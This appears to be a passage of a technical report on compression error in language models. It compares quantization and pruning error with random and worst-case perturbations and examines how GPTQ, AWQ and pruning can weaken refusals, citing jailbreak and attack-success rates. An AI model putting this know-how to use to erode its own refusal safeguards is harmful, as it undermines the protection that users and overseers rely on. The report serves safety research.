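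The theorem does not cover compressors that use data to shape the error. GPTQ, for example, is designed to minimise the error in a layer's outputs on calibration text, and Malinovskii and colleagues state that their theorem has "no direct bearing" on that problem. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with mean squares of 100 and 1. A weight error of 0.1 on the first input and an error of 1 on the second add equally to the squared output error, but the second has 100 times the squared weight error. A compressor that uses the inputs can move error onto the second weight, increasing t while reducing the damage. Jokar notes that weight error and output error are proportional within a layer only when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

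### A prediction from each weight's gradient

In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) tested a finer predictor that uses the actual error and gradient of every weight. They pre-registered the predictions and scoring rules for their main tests and labelled later analyses as post hoc.

Their measure of damage is the KL divergence between the original and the compressed model. It is zero at the original weights and cannot go below zero, so it has no first-order term there, whether or not training converged. Its leading term is ½EᵀFE, where F is the Fisher information matrix. To estimate this term, Lu and Ni let the model write a continuation of 256 tokens and compute the gradient g of its log-likelihood. For one continuation, the estimate is

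½(Σ g_i E_i)² = ½ Σ g_i² E_i² + Σ_{i<j} (g_i E_i)(g_j E_j)

The left side is half the square of the first-order shift in the continuation's log-likelihood. Lu and Ni's basic prediction keeps only the first sum on the right, which is half the sum over weights of squared gradient times squared error. It drops the second sum, which covers pairs of weights. This amounts to treating rounding error as independent noise, because the second sum averages to zero if the signs of the errors are independent of one another and of the gradient.

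They tested int8, which uses 8-bit integers with one step size per channel; fp8, which uses 8-bit floating-point numbers with one scale per matrix; and int4, which uses 4-bit integers with one step size per group of 128 weights.

On Qwen3-8B, scaling the rounding error from an eighth of its real size to its full size changed the ratio of measured to predicted KL by a factor of only 0.99 to 1.05, so the damage grew almost exactly with the square of the error. After calibration on int4 groups of 128, the formula predicted the KL for groups of 32, 64 and 256 to within 4%. Stochastic rounding multiplied the KL by 2.25, and the formula predicted 2.28. Uniform errors would give a factor of 2. The formula was more accurate because it uses the actual errors from each kind of rounding.

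Quadratic growth alone is weak evidence that the errors act randomly, since damage in the worst direction also grows quadratically while the expansion holds. A more direct test is to restore the prediction's terms for pairs of weights within each matrix. On Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B, this raised the predicted damage by at most 5% in any format. The signs of the rounding errors in these three models were therefore close to independent of the gradient, at least on text the models wrote.

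Predicting the absolute KL was harder, because a few continuations dominate the average. On Qwen3-8B, the top 5% of continuations accounted for up to 24% of the prediction, and the measured KL was 0.56 to 0.88 times the predicted value, depending on the set of continuations. Computing gradients at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit could inflate the prediction fourfold, because numerical errors became very large in a few sequences. Lu and Ni therefore dropped the largest 5% of values from both the measured and the predicted KL before averaging. They chose this rule after seeing the Qwen3-8B data, then applied it to other models.

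| Model | int8 | fp8 | int4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 5.18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.09 |

The table gives measured KL divided by predicted KL, so 1 is a perfect prediction. Three of the four models have at least one clear miss, each with a different cause.

### Two failures that do not depend on the signs

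In OLMo-2-7B, the int4 error was too large for a quadratic formula to predict the damage accurately. When Lu and Ni shrank the error to an eighth of its size, the ratio fell from 1.35 to 1.05. In their fit, a fourth-order term accounts for 22% of the full-size KL. The formula's failure could not be predicted from the amount of damage, since Qwen3-8B had a larger KL (29.7 nats per continuation against 20.6) and stayed quadratic. The failure is not evidence of a harmful alignment, because a fourth-order term can also add to the damage from random noise of the same size.

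The predictions for Qwen3-30B-A3B failed in the opposite way and were worst for small errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A slight change in the router's scores can swap one expert for another, so the output can jump, whereas the formula assumes smooth changes. The set of experts changed in 6.6% of routing decisions at a quarter of the int8 error and in 11.7% at the full error. The KL grew only as the 0.63 power of the error's scale, not the predicted square. It was 27 times the prediction at a quarter of the error and 4.1 times at the full error.

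Restoring the pairs of weights changed the prediction for this model by only 1% to 3%, so alignment was not the cause. Random noise should flip routing decisions in much the same way, though Lu and Ni did not test that. They report the whole result as an observation because their pre-registered test required the formula to hold for int4 on the dense model Qwen3-32B, and it did not.

### One matrix in Qwen3-32B

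When the int4 error on Qwen3-32B was scaled down to a quarter of its real size, the measured KL was still 4.0 times the prediction, so the size of the error was not the main reason the prediction was wrong.

Including pairs of weights from the same matrix in the prediction closed most of the gap between predicted and measured KL. This multiplied the int4 prediction by 3.63. At a quarter of the error, the measured KL was 0.93 times the new prediction with a plain average and 1.13 times with a trimmed average. Adding pairs from different matrices changed the prediction little more than randomly flipping the sign of each matrix's contribution would. Errors were therefore independent between matrices, but not within at least one matrix.

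That matrix is the down projection of the last layer, which turns the 25,600 intermediate values of the feed-forward block back into the vector that the model passes on. It accounts for 99% of what the pairs added to the predicted damage. Including the pairs multiplied the prediction for this matrix by 32 but raised the prediction for the rest of the model by only 2%, as in the smaller models.

In a pre-registered follow-up, Lu and Ni rounded parts of the model separately. Rounding only this matrix gave a KL of 196 nats per continuation, about seven times the 27 nats from rounding everything else. Rounding the whole model gave 193.

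Within the matrix, two of the 25,600 input columns account for about 91% of the excess. A column holds all the weights that multiply one intermediate value. When that value is large, the errors in its column add a fixed pattern to the layer's output, and the damage depends on how closely the pattern aligns with a direction that matters for the next token. The effects of the two columns had a correlation of 0.94 across continuations, so they reinforced each other. Lu and Ni found the two columns in a post hoc analysis of this one model.

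Stochastic rounding removed the alignment. *Model compression via distillation and quantization* (2018) shows that its effect on a layer's output approaches Gaussian noise as the layer gets larger. When Lu and Ni applied it to the problem matrix, including the pairs multiplied the predicted damage by 0.87 in one draw and 0.91 in another, compared with 32 under round-to-nearest. At a quarter of the error, the matrix's KL fell 15-fold, even though stochastic rounding makes the squared error larger. The damage had come from the particular direction of error that round-to-nearest happened to produce.

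The follow-up's overall results were mixed. With trimmed averages, the measured KL of this matrix was still 1.34 times the prediction with pairs, outside the 15% margin Lu and Ni set, but the plain averages agreed to within 2%.

### Explanations that failed

Lu and Ni expected the deadzone to be responsible, because errors that shrink many weights at once could add up along that direction. They recorded this prediction before examining the weights, and it failed. The correlation between errors and weights in the matrix was only 0.0018, and 18% of its weights rounded to zero. The last down projection of Qwen3-8B has nearly the same statistics but no alignment.

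The down projections of layers 1 to 4 did shrink in both models, with up to 65% of their weights rounding to zero. But including the pairs multiplied the predicted damage of these matrices by only 0.56 to 1.32. So the deadzone that did so much harm in unrotated activations is not enough to make weight errors add up in this way.

The row and column averages of the errors looked no more unusual than those in the control matrices. The matrix's int8 error showed no alignment with the gradient, so the matrix is not sensitive to every kind of rounding. The alignment appears only when the int4 error is compared with the gradient, and its cause is unknown.

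Chance is an unlikely explanation. Lu and Ni calculate that errors with independent signs would reach a factor of 32 with a probability below 1.1 in a million. The model has 448 matrices, so the probability of this happening in at least one of them is below 0.05% (own arithmetic).

### How far one coherent matrix is from the worst case

An alignment that multiplies the damage by 32 is far more than independent noise would produce, but far less than a deliberate search could reach. The matrix has about 131 million weights. Lu and Ni's 256 continuations give 256 gradients, which span at most 256 directions, so the worst direction has at least 1/256 of the total curvature. A random direction has 1/131,000,000 of it on average. Under the quadratic formula, the worst error would therefore do at least 512,000 times as much damage as random noise of the same length (own arithmetic). The formula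 would become inaccurate long before the damage got that large, so the figure is useful only for ranking the directions.

On that scale, the rounding error in this matrix is much closer to random noise than to the worst case, yet it caused most of the damage to the whole model. A compression error that is far from the worst case can therefore do several times the damage that a noise model predicts if it is slightly aligned with one sensitive matrix.

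How often this happens is unclear. Across the 19 combinations of model and format that Lu and Ni had on file, no other matrix exceeded a factor of 6.4. They built a screening tool that includes the pairs within each matrix and flags any matrix that has a factor of at least 10 and accounts for at least 5% of the predicted KL. They then tested it on Mistral-7B-v0.3, from a model family they had not used before.

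The pre-registered criterion was a measured KL between 0.75 and 1.5 times the prediction. All six configurations passed, with ratios of 1.03 to 1.12. Three used a single format, and three mixed formats across layers to stay within a KL budget. But the simple formula without pairs also met the criterion for all six, and the largest factor for any matrix was 2.6. The test supports the independence assumption for Mistral, but it does not show that the tool would catch another matrix like the one in Qwen3-32B.

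For mixed configurations, the tool picks the layers whose predicted damage is low, and some of them have low predictions only because the calibration sample understated their damage. Lu and Ni estimate that this selection makes the true damage 16% to 44% higher than predicted when the tool uses eight calibration sequences, and about 2% higher when it uses 256.

### KL on ordinary text and particular behaviours

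Predicting the average KL well does not guarantee predicting every behaviour well. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that perplexity correctly ranked 33 of 34 pairs of activation quantizers by damage to factual question answering, but understated that damage. In the best-tuned settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%, and the lost facts were mostly rare. For 3-bit weights, *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) reports that correcting only the bottom half of the layers did better on perplexity but worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

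The average can hide a change in refusals even more easily, because a refusal often depends on the first few tokens of a reply. If the probability of opening with a refusal falls from 95% to 50%, the KL at that token is only about 0.5 nats (own arithmetic). Rounding Mistral to int4 produced a KL of 12.1 nats per continuation, and Lu and Ni's tightest budget was 1.35 nats. A model could meet that budget even on harmful requests and still refuse about half as often. A large KL can also come from changes in wording that leave every refusal in place.

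## Quantizers that use calibration data

Round-to-nearest rounds each weight without considering how the errors combine. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used quantizers for language models, first run sample text through the model and use the recorded layer inputs to choose how to distribute the error across the weights. Their error should therefore do less harm than random error of the same length on text like the sample, but it can do more harm on other text. The sample is usually general text with few harmful requests, so refusals could be among the behaviours that are harmed more.

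### The error in a layer's outputs

A linear layer multiplies its input x by the weight matrix W, so a compression error E in W changes the output by Ex. The average squared change over the calibration text is tr(E H_X Eᵀ), where H_X is the average of xxᵀ. The diagonal of H_X holds the mean square of each coordinate of x, and the other entries hold the mean product of each pair of coordinates.

Nagel and colleagues derive this objective from the Hessian of the loss. For two weights in a layer, the Hessian entry is the product of their inputs and the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs they feed, averaged over the data. If the second derivatives between different outputs are zero, and each output's own second derivative is the same for every input, then each row of W can be optimized separately, without knowledge of later layers.

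This simplification drops every interaction between rows. For the two damaging columns in Lu and Ni's Qwen3-32B matrix, the objective would penalize the errors heavily because the inputs are large, but it would not account for the direction in which the errors across many rows jointly shift the output.

### How GPTQ corrects its errors

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it shifts all the columns not yet rounded to cancel as much of the new output error as possible, using the inverse of H_X to calculate the size of each shift. It then rounds the shifted weights, so a weight can end up more than half a step from its original value. The update rule comes from an older pruning method, and SparseGPT uses the same idea to prune language models.

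In a row with two weights whose inputs have mean square 1 and correlation 0.9, weight errors e₁ and e₂ produce a mean squared output error of e₁² + e₂² + 1.8e₁e₂. If rounding the first weight leaves an error of 0.1 and the second weight is unchanged, the output error is 0.01. Shifting the second weight by −0.09 lowers the output error to 0.0019, because the two weight errors nearly cancel in the output, but it raises the total squared weight error from 0.01 to 0.0181. On inputs with correlation −0.9, the same two weight errors reinforce each other.

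| Error in the two weights | Squared weight error | Cost at correlation 0.9 | Cost at correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0), no correction | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| (0.1, −0.09), corrected | 0.0181 | 0.0019 | 0.0343 |
| Random direction, same length as corrected | 0.0181 | 0.0181 on average | 0.0181 on average |
| Worst direction, same length as corrected | 0.0181 | 0.0344 | 0.0344 |

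Without the correction, the error does exactly as much damage as a random error of the same length does on average, under either correlation. The corrected error does close to the least possible damage for its length on inputs like the calibration data, and close to the most possible on inputs with the reversed correlation (own arithmetic). With only two weights, the worst error does just 1.9 times as much damage as the random average, so the example shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in a real layer.

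Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. On OPT-175B, 4-bit GPTQ gave a perplexity of 8.37 on Wikipedia text, compared with 8.34 for the unquantized model and 10.54 for round-to-nearest on the same kind of grid. At 3 bits, GPTQ gave 8.68, while round-to-nearest gave about 7,300. Round-to-nearest has the smaller weight error on a given grid, so GPTQ's advantage must come from how it distributes the error across the weights.

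### The worst and the average weights

In *QuIP*, Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) prove how well this kind of correction can work. They define a family of methods that round one column at a time and add to each column a linear function of the errors so far. They find the best function that depends only on H_X and show that GPTQ implements it.

Their "worst case" is the worst set of original weights for a given H_X, whereas the worst-case perturbation discussed so far is the most damaging error for given weights. Their "average case" takes the weights as uniformly distributed between grid points. The results depend on the decomposition H_X = (U + I)D(U + I)ᵀ, where U has entries only above the diagonal and D only on it. In units of the squared step, and for each row of the matrix, the output error is

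- tr(D)/12 on average and tr(D)/4 at worst with the best correction;
- tr(H_X)/12 on average for round-to-nearest without correction.

In the two-weight example, the first entry of D is 0.19, the part of the first input's variance that cannot be predicted from the second input. The second entry is 1 because no weight remains to correct the last weight's error. tr(D) is therefore 1.19. Since tr(H_X) is 2, correction removes about 40% of the average output error. Chee and colleagues found that tr(D) was at most 0.65 times tr(H_X) across OPT models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

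The worst-case error is three times the average only because of the magnitudes of the rounding errors, which are all half a step in the worst case. Their signs don't matter, because the correction has already cancelled the interactions between them. Without correction, the signs can also increase the error. In the example, the error is 0.95 when two roundings are off by half a step in the same direction, compared with at most 0.30 with correction (own arithmetic).

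That protection holds only for inputs with the same H_X as the calibration text. In the example, the corrected error's squared length is 40% greater than the plain error's, averaged over both roundings. The corrected error has 0.42 times the effect of random error of the same length on the calibration inputs, and 1.58 times the effect on the reversed inputs (own arithmetic).

If the inputs are uncorrelated, H_X is diagonal and D equals H_X, so GPTQ reduces to round-to-nearest. Chee and colleagues therefore randomly rotate the weights and inputs before rounding, and prove that the correction then helps more when the inputs vary in fewer directions. In the OPT models, the vast majority of H_X matrices had fewer than a quarter of their eigenvalues above 1% of the largest.

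Error in the remaining directions barely changes the layer's output on the calibration text, so a calibrated quantizer tends to put error there. GPTQ adds 1% of the average diagonal value to each diagonal entry of H_X to keep the computation stable, which also puts a small minimum penalty on error in directions the sample never uses. The error does harm in practice only if other text uses those directions.

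### Choosing between up and down

GPTQ moves weights before rounding them, whereas AdaRound (Nagel et al.) only rounds each weight to the level just below or just above it. AdaRound gives each weight a number between 0 (down) and 1 (up), adjusts these numbers to reduce the output error on unlabelled data, and adds a penalty that gradually forces them to 0 or 1.

*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* reports that AdaRound raised accuracy from 52.29% with round-to-nearest to 69.58% in the ResNet18 layer where almost half of the random roundings beat round-to-nearest. Frantar and colleagues give 69.76% for the uncompressed network. AdaRound's weight error cannot be smaller than that of round-to-nearest, so the gain comes from which way it rounds each weight. Rounding every weight up had reduced the same network to chance accuracy, with an error vector only about twice as long as that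 of round-to-nearest.

Later methods apply the same idea to language models. *SignRoundV2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tunes the rounding and the step size together to reproduce each block's output. For Llama 2 70B at 2 bits in groups of 128, it reports an average accuracy of 68.39% on five tasks, compared with 34.38% for GPTQ, 35.49% for AWQ and 72.41% for the uncompressed model. Part of this gain comes from better step sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error's direction.

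Cheng and colleagues also reject the usual assumption that the gradient is near zero, arguing that it fails once quantization raises the loss a lot. To decide which layers need more bits, they multiply each error by its gradient and add up the absolute values, because signed products can cancel and make the score unstable. The resulting score is the first-order increase in loss that errors of those magnitudes would cause if every sign were as bad as possible, which may be far more than the increase they actually cause.

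### AWQ changes magnitudes

In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observe that a few input channels carry much larger activations than the rest. When they rounded OPT-6.7B's weights to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest activations at 16 bits brought perplexity down to 11.39. Choosing the 1% by weight size instead gave 22.37, and choosing it at random gave 24.23. The damage from rounding a weight therefore depended far more on the size of its input than on the size of the weight.

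AWQ gets a similar benefit without storing any weights at 16 bits. It multiplies an important channel's weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the channel's input by s, which leaves the uncompressed output unchanged. If the group's rounding step stays the same, the channel's effective error shrinks by a factor of s. For example, if two inputs have mean squares of 100 and 1, doubling the weights on the first reduces the expected output error from 101 to 26 units (own arithmetic).

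If the scaling factor s is too large, the scaled weights become the largest in their groups and widen the step for the other weights. With s = 2 for the top 1% of channels, perplexity was 11.92, but with s = 4 it rose to 12.36 because the step changed in 21.2% of groups. AWQ therefore sets each channel's factor to its average activation magnitude raised to a power between 0 and 1, and searches for the power that gives the smallest output error in the layer.

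After scaling the weights, AWQ still rounds them to nearest. The scaling makes errors smaller where inputs are large but does not coordinate their signs, whereas GPTQ is designed to correlate the errors of different weights. In the two-weight example, both inputs are equally large, so AWQ's scaling would change nothing, and its error would not grow when the correlation between the inputs reversed. AWQ's error should therefore resemble random noise with unequal magnitudes more closely than GPTQ's does.

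### Text unlike the calibration text

Lin and colleagues tested this difference by calibrating OPT-6.7B at 3 bits on either medical abstracts from PubMed or emails from Enron, then measuring perplexity on both.

| Test text | GPTQ, same kind of text | GPTQ, other kind | AWQ, same kind | AWQ, other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts | 32.48 | 34.81 | 32.56 | 33.16 |
| Enron emails | 45.52 | 50.41 | 44.57 | 45.07 |

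Calibrating on the wrong text raised perplexity by 7% and 11% with GPTQ, and by 2% and 1% with AWQ. This is consistent with the two-weight example, but it doesn't show that GPTQ's error became worse than random, because there are no figures for round-to-nearest or random noise on the same texts.

In other results from Lin and colleagues, GPTQ did score below round-to-nearest. On a Python programming benchmark, a 4-bit CodeLlama-7B solved 37.51% of problems on the first attempt with round-to-nearest and 31.97% with GPTQ, compared with 38.53% uncompressed. A 3-bit image-captioning model given no examples scored 46.07 with round-to-nearest and 29.84 with GPTQ. GPTQ did better on school mathematics, where Llama-2-13B answered 24.26% of questions correctly with GPTQ and 21.23% with round-to-nearest.

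Mismatched calibration text may explain some of GPTQ's failures, but some of the losses may come from the order in which it rounds columns. On LLaMA-7B at 4 bits, GPTQ did worse than round-to-nearest on Wikipedia text (a perplexity of 6.22 against 5.96), and rounding the columns in a different order lowered GPTQ's perplexity to 5.83. A competing method's developers ran these comparisons.

### Harmful requests and the calibration sample

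The same mechanism could weaken refusals. If harmful requests produce layer inputs with correlations that are rare in the calibration text, GPTQ may place its error where it disturbs the model's responses to those requests. This is plausible, but perplexity on emails and abstracts is not evidence about refusals. Harmful requests also share much of their vocabulary and grammar with ordinary text, which could keep the mismatch in correlations small.

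Adding a few harmful requests to the calibration sample might not help much. Suppose they make up 1% of the inputs in the two-weight example and have correlation −0.9, while the rest have 0.9. GPTQ then shifts the second weight by −0.088 instead of −0.09, and the output error on harmful requests falls only from 0.0343 to 0.0337. With a share of 10%, the error is still 0.0281, nearly three times what it would be without any correction (own arithmetic). This is a hard case because the two kinds of text need opposite corrections. A small share could help much more if harmful requests used input directions that ordinary text barely uses.

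Even if the calibration sample were full of harmful requests, GPTQ would still minimize the average error in the layer outputs for those requests. It would give no extra weight to the few output directions that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, change the objective and keep the calibration text harmless, using 128 samples of Wikipedia text. They tune rotations and scalings that cancel out in the uncompressed model, so the tuning can affect behaviour only through the quantization error. GPTQ then does the final rounding, with both weights and activations at 4 bits.

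Their loss compares the compressed model's token probabilities p_Q with those of the chat model, p_FT, and of the pre-trained model from which developers made it, p_PT:

L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

The first term uses the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and draws the compressed model towards the chat model. The second uses the 500 tokens on which the chat and pre-trained models differ most, and pushes the compressed model away from the pre-trained one. The weight α is 0.75. The text contains no safety examples, so the information about safety comes from the difference between the chat and pre-trained models.

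Wee and colleagues compared four losses within the same compression method. The main measure is SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, privacy and mental health. Before compression, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% and the pre-trained version scored 50.3%.

| Loss used for tuning | Squared output error | Perplexity | SafetyBench |
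|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.4374 | 8.37 | 57.2% |
| KL, all tokens | 0.4489 | 8.28 | 58.0% |
| KL, most likely tokens | 0.4568 | 8.29 | 57.5% |
| Contrastive | 0.4564 | 8.41 | 60.1% |

The last two rows have almost the same output error, but their safety scores differ by 2.6 points. The loss with the smallest output error had the lowest safety score. On this benchmark, output error predicted safety poorly, and a quantizer could produce a less harmful error of the same size.

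The size of the benefit is less certain. Wee and colleagues chose α and the number of tokens after comparing settings on the same model and benchmark. The score varied irregularly with α: 58.7% at 0.2, 58.1% at 0.5 and 60.1% at 0.75. The gains over OSTQuant, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, were only 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. With 11,435 questions, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.5 points (own calculation). On Llama-3.1-8B, scores improved by 8.4 points on privacy and property questions and by 2.8 on questions about illegal activities.

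The contrastive term can also leave the loss with no lower limit. With α = 1 and all tokens included, the loss keeps falling as the compressed model's probability approaches zero for any token to which the pre-trained model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. Wee and colleagues argue instead that this loss is lowest when the compressed model matches the chat model. In their test of this version, perplexity rose to 69,031, while restricting the second term to 500 tokens kept it at 8.43.

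Choosing the safe answer to a multiple-choice question is different from refusing a harmful request. Wee and colleagues also report that, of the methods compared, theirs left Qwen2-7B most resistant to the harmful requests in AdvBench, which is closer to a test of refusal. Their results for GPTQ without rotations provide little evidence about weight compression, because 4-bit activations had already broken the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 60.80 and average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell from 68% to 36%, so the SafetyBench score of 36.6% reflects a general loss of capability.

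Xu and colleagues use harmful requests as calibration data for the key-value cache. In one step, they measure the damage in the most sensitive layer with 20 prompts, 19 of which are direct harmful requests. They use the prompts to find where rounding weakens refusals, rather than to fit weight errors to them.

Wee and colleagues leave the effect of different calibration sets on safety to future work. A direct test would compress one chat model with GPTQ several times, keeping the number of calibration tokens and the quantization grid fixed. In some runs, harmful requests and the model's refusals would replace part of the general calibration text. The test would then measure how often each compressed model refuses new harmful requests. Each calibration set produces a different fixed error, so the test would also need runs with several different samples of general text alone, to show how much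 refusal rates vary with the choice of sample.

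## Pruning the smallest weights

Plain pruning changes only the weights it deletes, so the choice of which weights to delete fully determines the error. Common methods choose the weights that seem to matter least.

### Three ways to choose what to delete

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. *Wanda++* (2025) notes that this method assumes the inputs to different weights have similar magnitudes. The few large input channels that AWQ protects violate this assumption.

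Wanda, the method proposed in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), scores each weight by its magnitude times the norm of its input over some calibration text. It deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose one weight is 0.02 with a typical input of 10, and another is 0.1 with a typical input of 1. The first contributes about 0.2 to the output and the second about 0.1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, while Wanda deletes the second and causes a quarter as much squared output error.

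SparseGPT also changes the weights it keeps. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), it reconstructs each layer's output using an inverse Hessian, as GPTQ does. In the two-weight example used for GPTQ, with correlation 0.9, suppose the weights are 0.1 and 0.5. Deleting the first and raising the second to 0.59 gives the same small output error as GPTQ's correction, but raises the pair's squared norm from 0.26 to 0.35 (own arithmetic). SparseGPT's weight error therefore includes changes to the kept weights as well as the deletions, and it need not reduce the matrix's norm. Like GPTQ's error, it also depends on the correlations in the calibration text.

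*SparseGPT* (2023) reports deleting 60% of the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, more than 100 billion from each, with a negligible increase in perplexity.

### The length and direction of the error

For Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1, half of the weights lie within 0.67 of zero. These account for 7.1% of the squared norm, so deleting them produces an error with 27% of the weights' norm. Deleting a random half would remove 50% of the squared norm.

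When pruning leaves the kept weights unchanged, the error E is −W on the deleted weights and zero elsewhere, so E·W equals −‖E‖². The cosine between the error and the weights is therefore −‖E‖/‖W‖, or −0.27 when the smallest half is deleted. For a random direction over ten million weights, the cosine is typically about ±0.0003.

| Change to Gaussian weights | Squared error, share of squared norm | Error length, share of norm | Cosine with the weights |
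|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the smallest 20% | 0.4% | 6.5% | −0.07 |
| Delete the smallest 25% | 0.8% | 9% | −0.09 |
| Delete the smallest 50% | 7.1% | 27% | −0.27 |
| Delete the smallest 75% | 28% | 53% | −0.53 |
| Delete a random 50% | 50% | 71% | −0.71 |
| Delete a random 7.1% | 7.1% | 27% | −0.27 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.1% | 27% | about ±0.0003 |

All of these figures are this report's own calculations, and the last row assumes ten million weights. Deleting the smallest quarter of the weights gives an error about as long as the 4-bit rounding error that Kaya measured, so 50% pruning is a much larger change than ordinary 4-bit rounding. Rounding also barely changes the norm of the weights, whereas deleting the smallest half lowers it by 3.6%. Independent noise of the same length as that pruning error raises the norm by 3.5%.

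These figures show why pruning error is not random in the sense used so far. A random mask that deletes a share p of the weights changes a behaviour score by −p(g·W) on average, to first order. Unlike the average for Gaussian noise, this need not be zero. If shrinking all the weights slightly would weaken a behaviour, random deletions will tend to weaken it too, and averaging over more masks will not remove the effect.

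Pruning error is not the worst case either, because magnitude pruning doesn't use the gradient of the behaviour. It minimizes the norm of the error for a given number of deleted weights. The error has a cosine of −0.27 with the weights, which doesn't mean it is equally aligned with a harmful direction. Its component along the weights scales every weight down by 7%, and the other 93% of the squared error is orthogonal to them.

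### Pruning error against rounding error

Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning vs Quantization*, compared pruning and quantization error at equal storage. They matched 50% pruning with 8 bits and 75% pruning with 4 bits, ignoring the storage needed to record which weights were removed. For Gaussian weights, the signal-to-error ratio was 19.1 decibels for 4-bit rounding and 5.6 decibels for 75% pruning. The norm of the error was therefore 11% of the norm of the weights for rounding and 53% for pruning (own arithmetic).

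Outliers narrow the gap between quantization and pruning error because they widen quantization's rounding step but hardly affect pruning, which removes only weights near zero. In simulations with heavy-tailed weights, quantization still had the smaller error in most cases. Pruning did better only with severe outliers and very high compression, equivalent to 2 or 3 bits per weight. The weight matrices of 46 pre-trained models from a public collection and three language models followed the same pattern. Kuzmin and colleagues also compared errors in layer outputs, using bounds that hold for any compression algorithm, and quantization mostly had the smaller error at moderate compression.

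At equal storage, pruning therefore produces a longer error than quantization. The error from 50% pruning is about 45 times as long as the 0.6% error implied for 8-bit rounding in groups of 64 (own arithmetic). If a model still refuses after 8-bit rounding but not after 50% pruning, the difference in error length alone could explain it.

### Do small weights matter little?

Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning criterion from 1989, starts from the quadratic expansion of the loss. It drops the gradient term and all interactions between weights, so the estimated increase in loss from deleting weight i is ½hᵢwᵢ², where hᵢ is the curvature for that weight. If curvature is unrelated to size, deleting the smallest half of the weights raises the loss a seventh as much as deleting a random half. This increase also equals the average increase from Gaussian noise of equal length (own arithmetic). On this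 account, magnitude pruning would be a small perturbation, no worse than random noise of the same size.

The assumption fails when small weights have high curvature. For the squared error in a layer's outputs, the curvature of a weight is proportional to the mean square of its input. Wanda's score is then proportional to the square root of the increase in error that Optimal Brain Damage estimates for removing the weight. Comparing Wanda with magnitude pruning therefore tests whether size alone is a good basis for choosing which weights to prune.

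*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) measured the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after pruning with each of the three methods. The paper reports two figures for each setting, and the table gives the first.

| Weights deleted | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.00 | 6.92 | 7.00 |
| 60% | 1,920 | 10.79 | 10.20 |
| 70% | about 50,000 | 77.08 | 27.77 |

*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports a perplexity of 5.47 for the unpruned model on Wikipedia text. From that baseline, magnitude pruning at 50% raises the loss by 1.07 nats per token and Wanda raises it by 0.24 (own arithmetic). The increase is over four times as large with magnitude pruning, even though that method makes the smallest possible total change to the weights for that number of deletions. The gap at 50% is far wider in OPT-1.3B, where perplexity is 1,818 with magnitude pruning and 18.39 with Wanda. Many small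 weights evidently matter a good deal because their inputs are large.

Wanda's score also leaves out the first-order gradient and interactions between weights. *Wanda++* cites earlier research in which the gradient remained important for choosing which weights to prune, and it adds gradients computed within a region of the model to the score. Each deletion error has the opposite sign to its weight, so the interactions average out only if the pattern of signs in the weights is unrelated to the Hessian.

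The quadratic expansion itself is no longer accurate at these sparsities. Raising sparsity from 50% to 60% increases the error of Gaussian weights only from 27% to 36% of their norm. If the damage from magnitude pruning grew with the squared error, the loss would rise by 1.9 nats at 60%, but it rises by 5.9 (own arithmetic). Optimal Brain Damage can still help rank weights for deletion, but the loss increases it predicts for individual weights no longer add up to the actual increase.

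### Refusal after pruning

According to the review *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), pruning fragments the parts of a network that matter for safety, and jailbreak prompts then look to the model more like legitimate requests. Measurements of refusal in pruned models are less consistent than this claim suggests.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, deleted half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and sent it 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, pruned the same model to the same sparsity. They combined 225 harmful tasks with 10 jailbreaks to make 2,250 prompts, and used the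 classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each reply safe or unsafe.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 50% deleted | No refusal phrase, plain requests | No refusal phrase, adversarial suffix | Unsafe reply, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 9% | 30.4% |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 24.7% |
| Wanda | 17% | 24% | 24.8% |
| SparseGPT | not tested | not tested | 26.6% |

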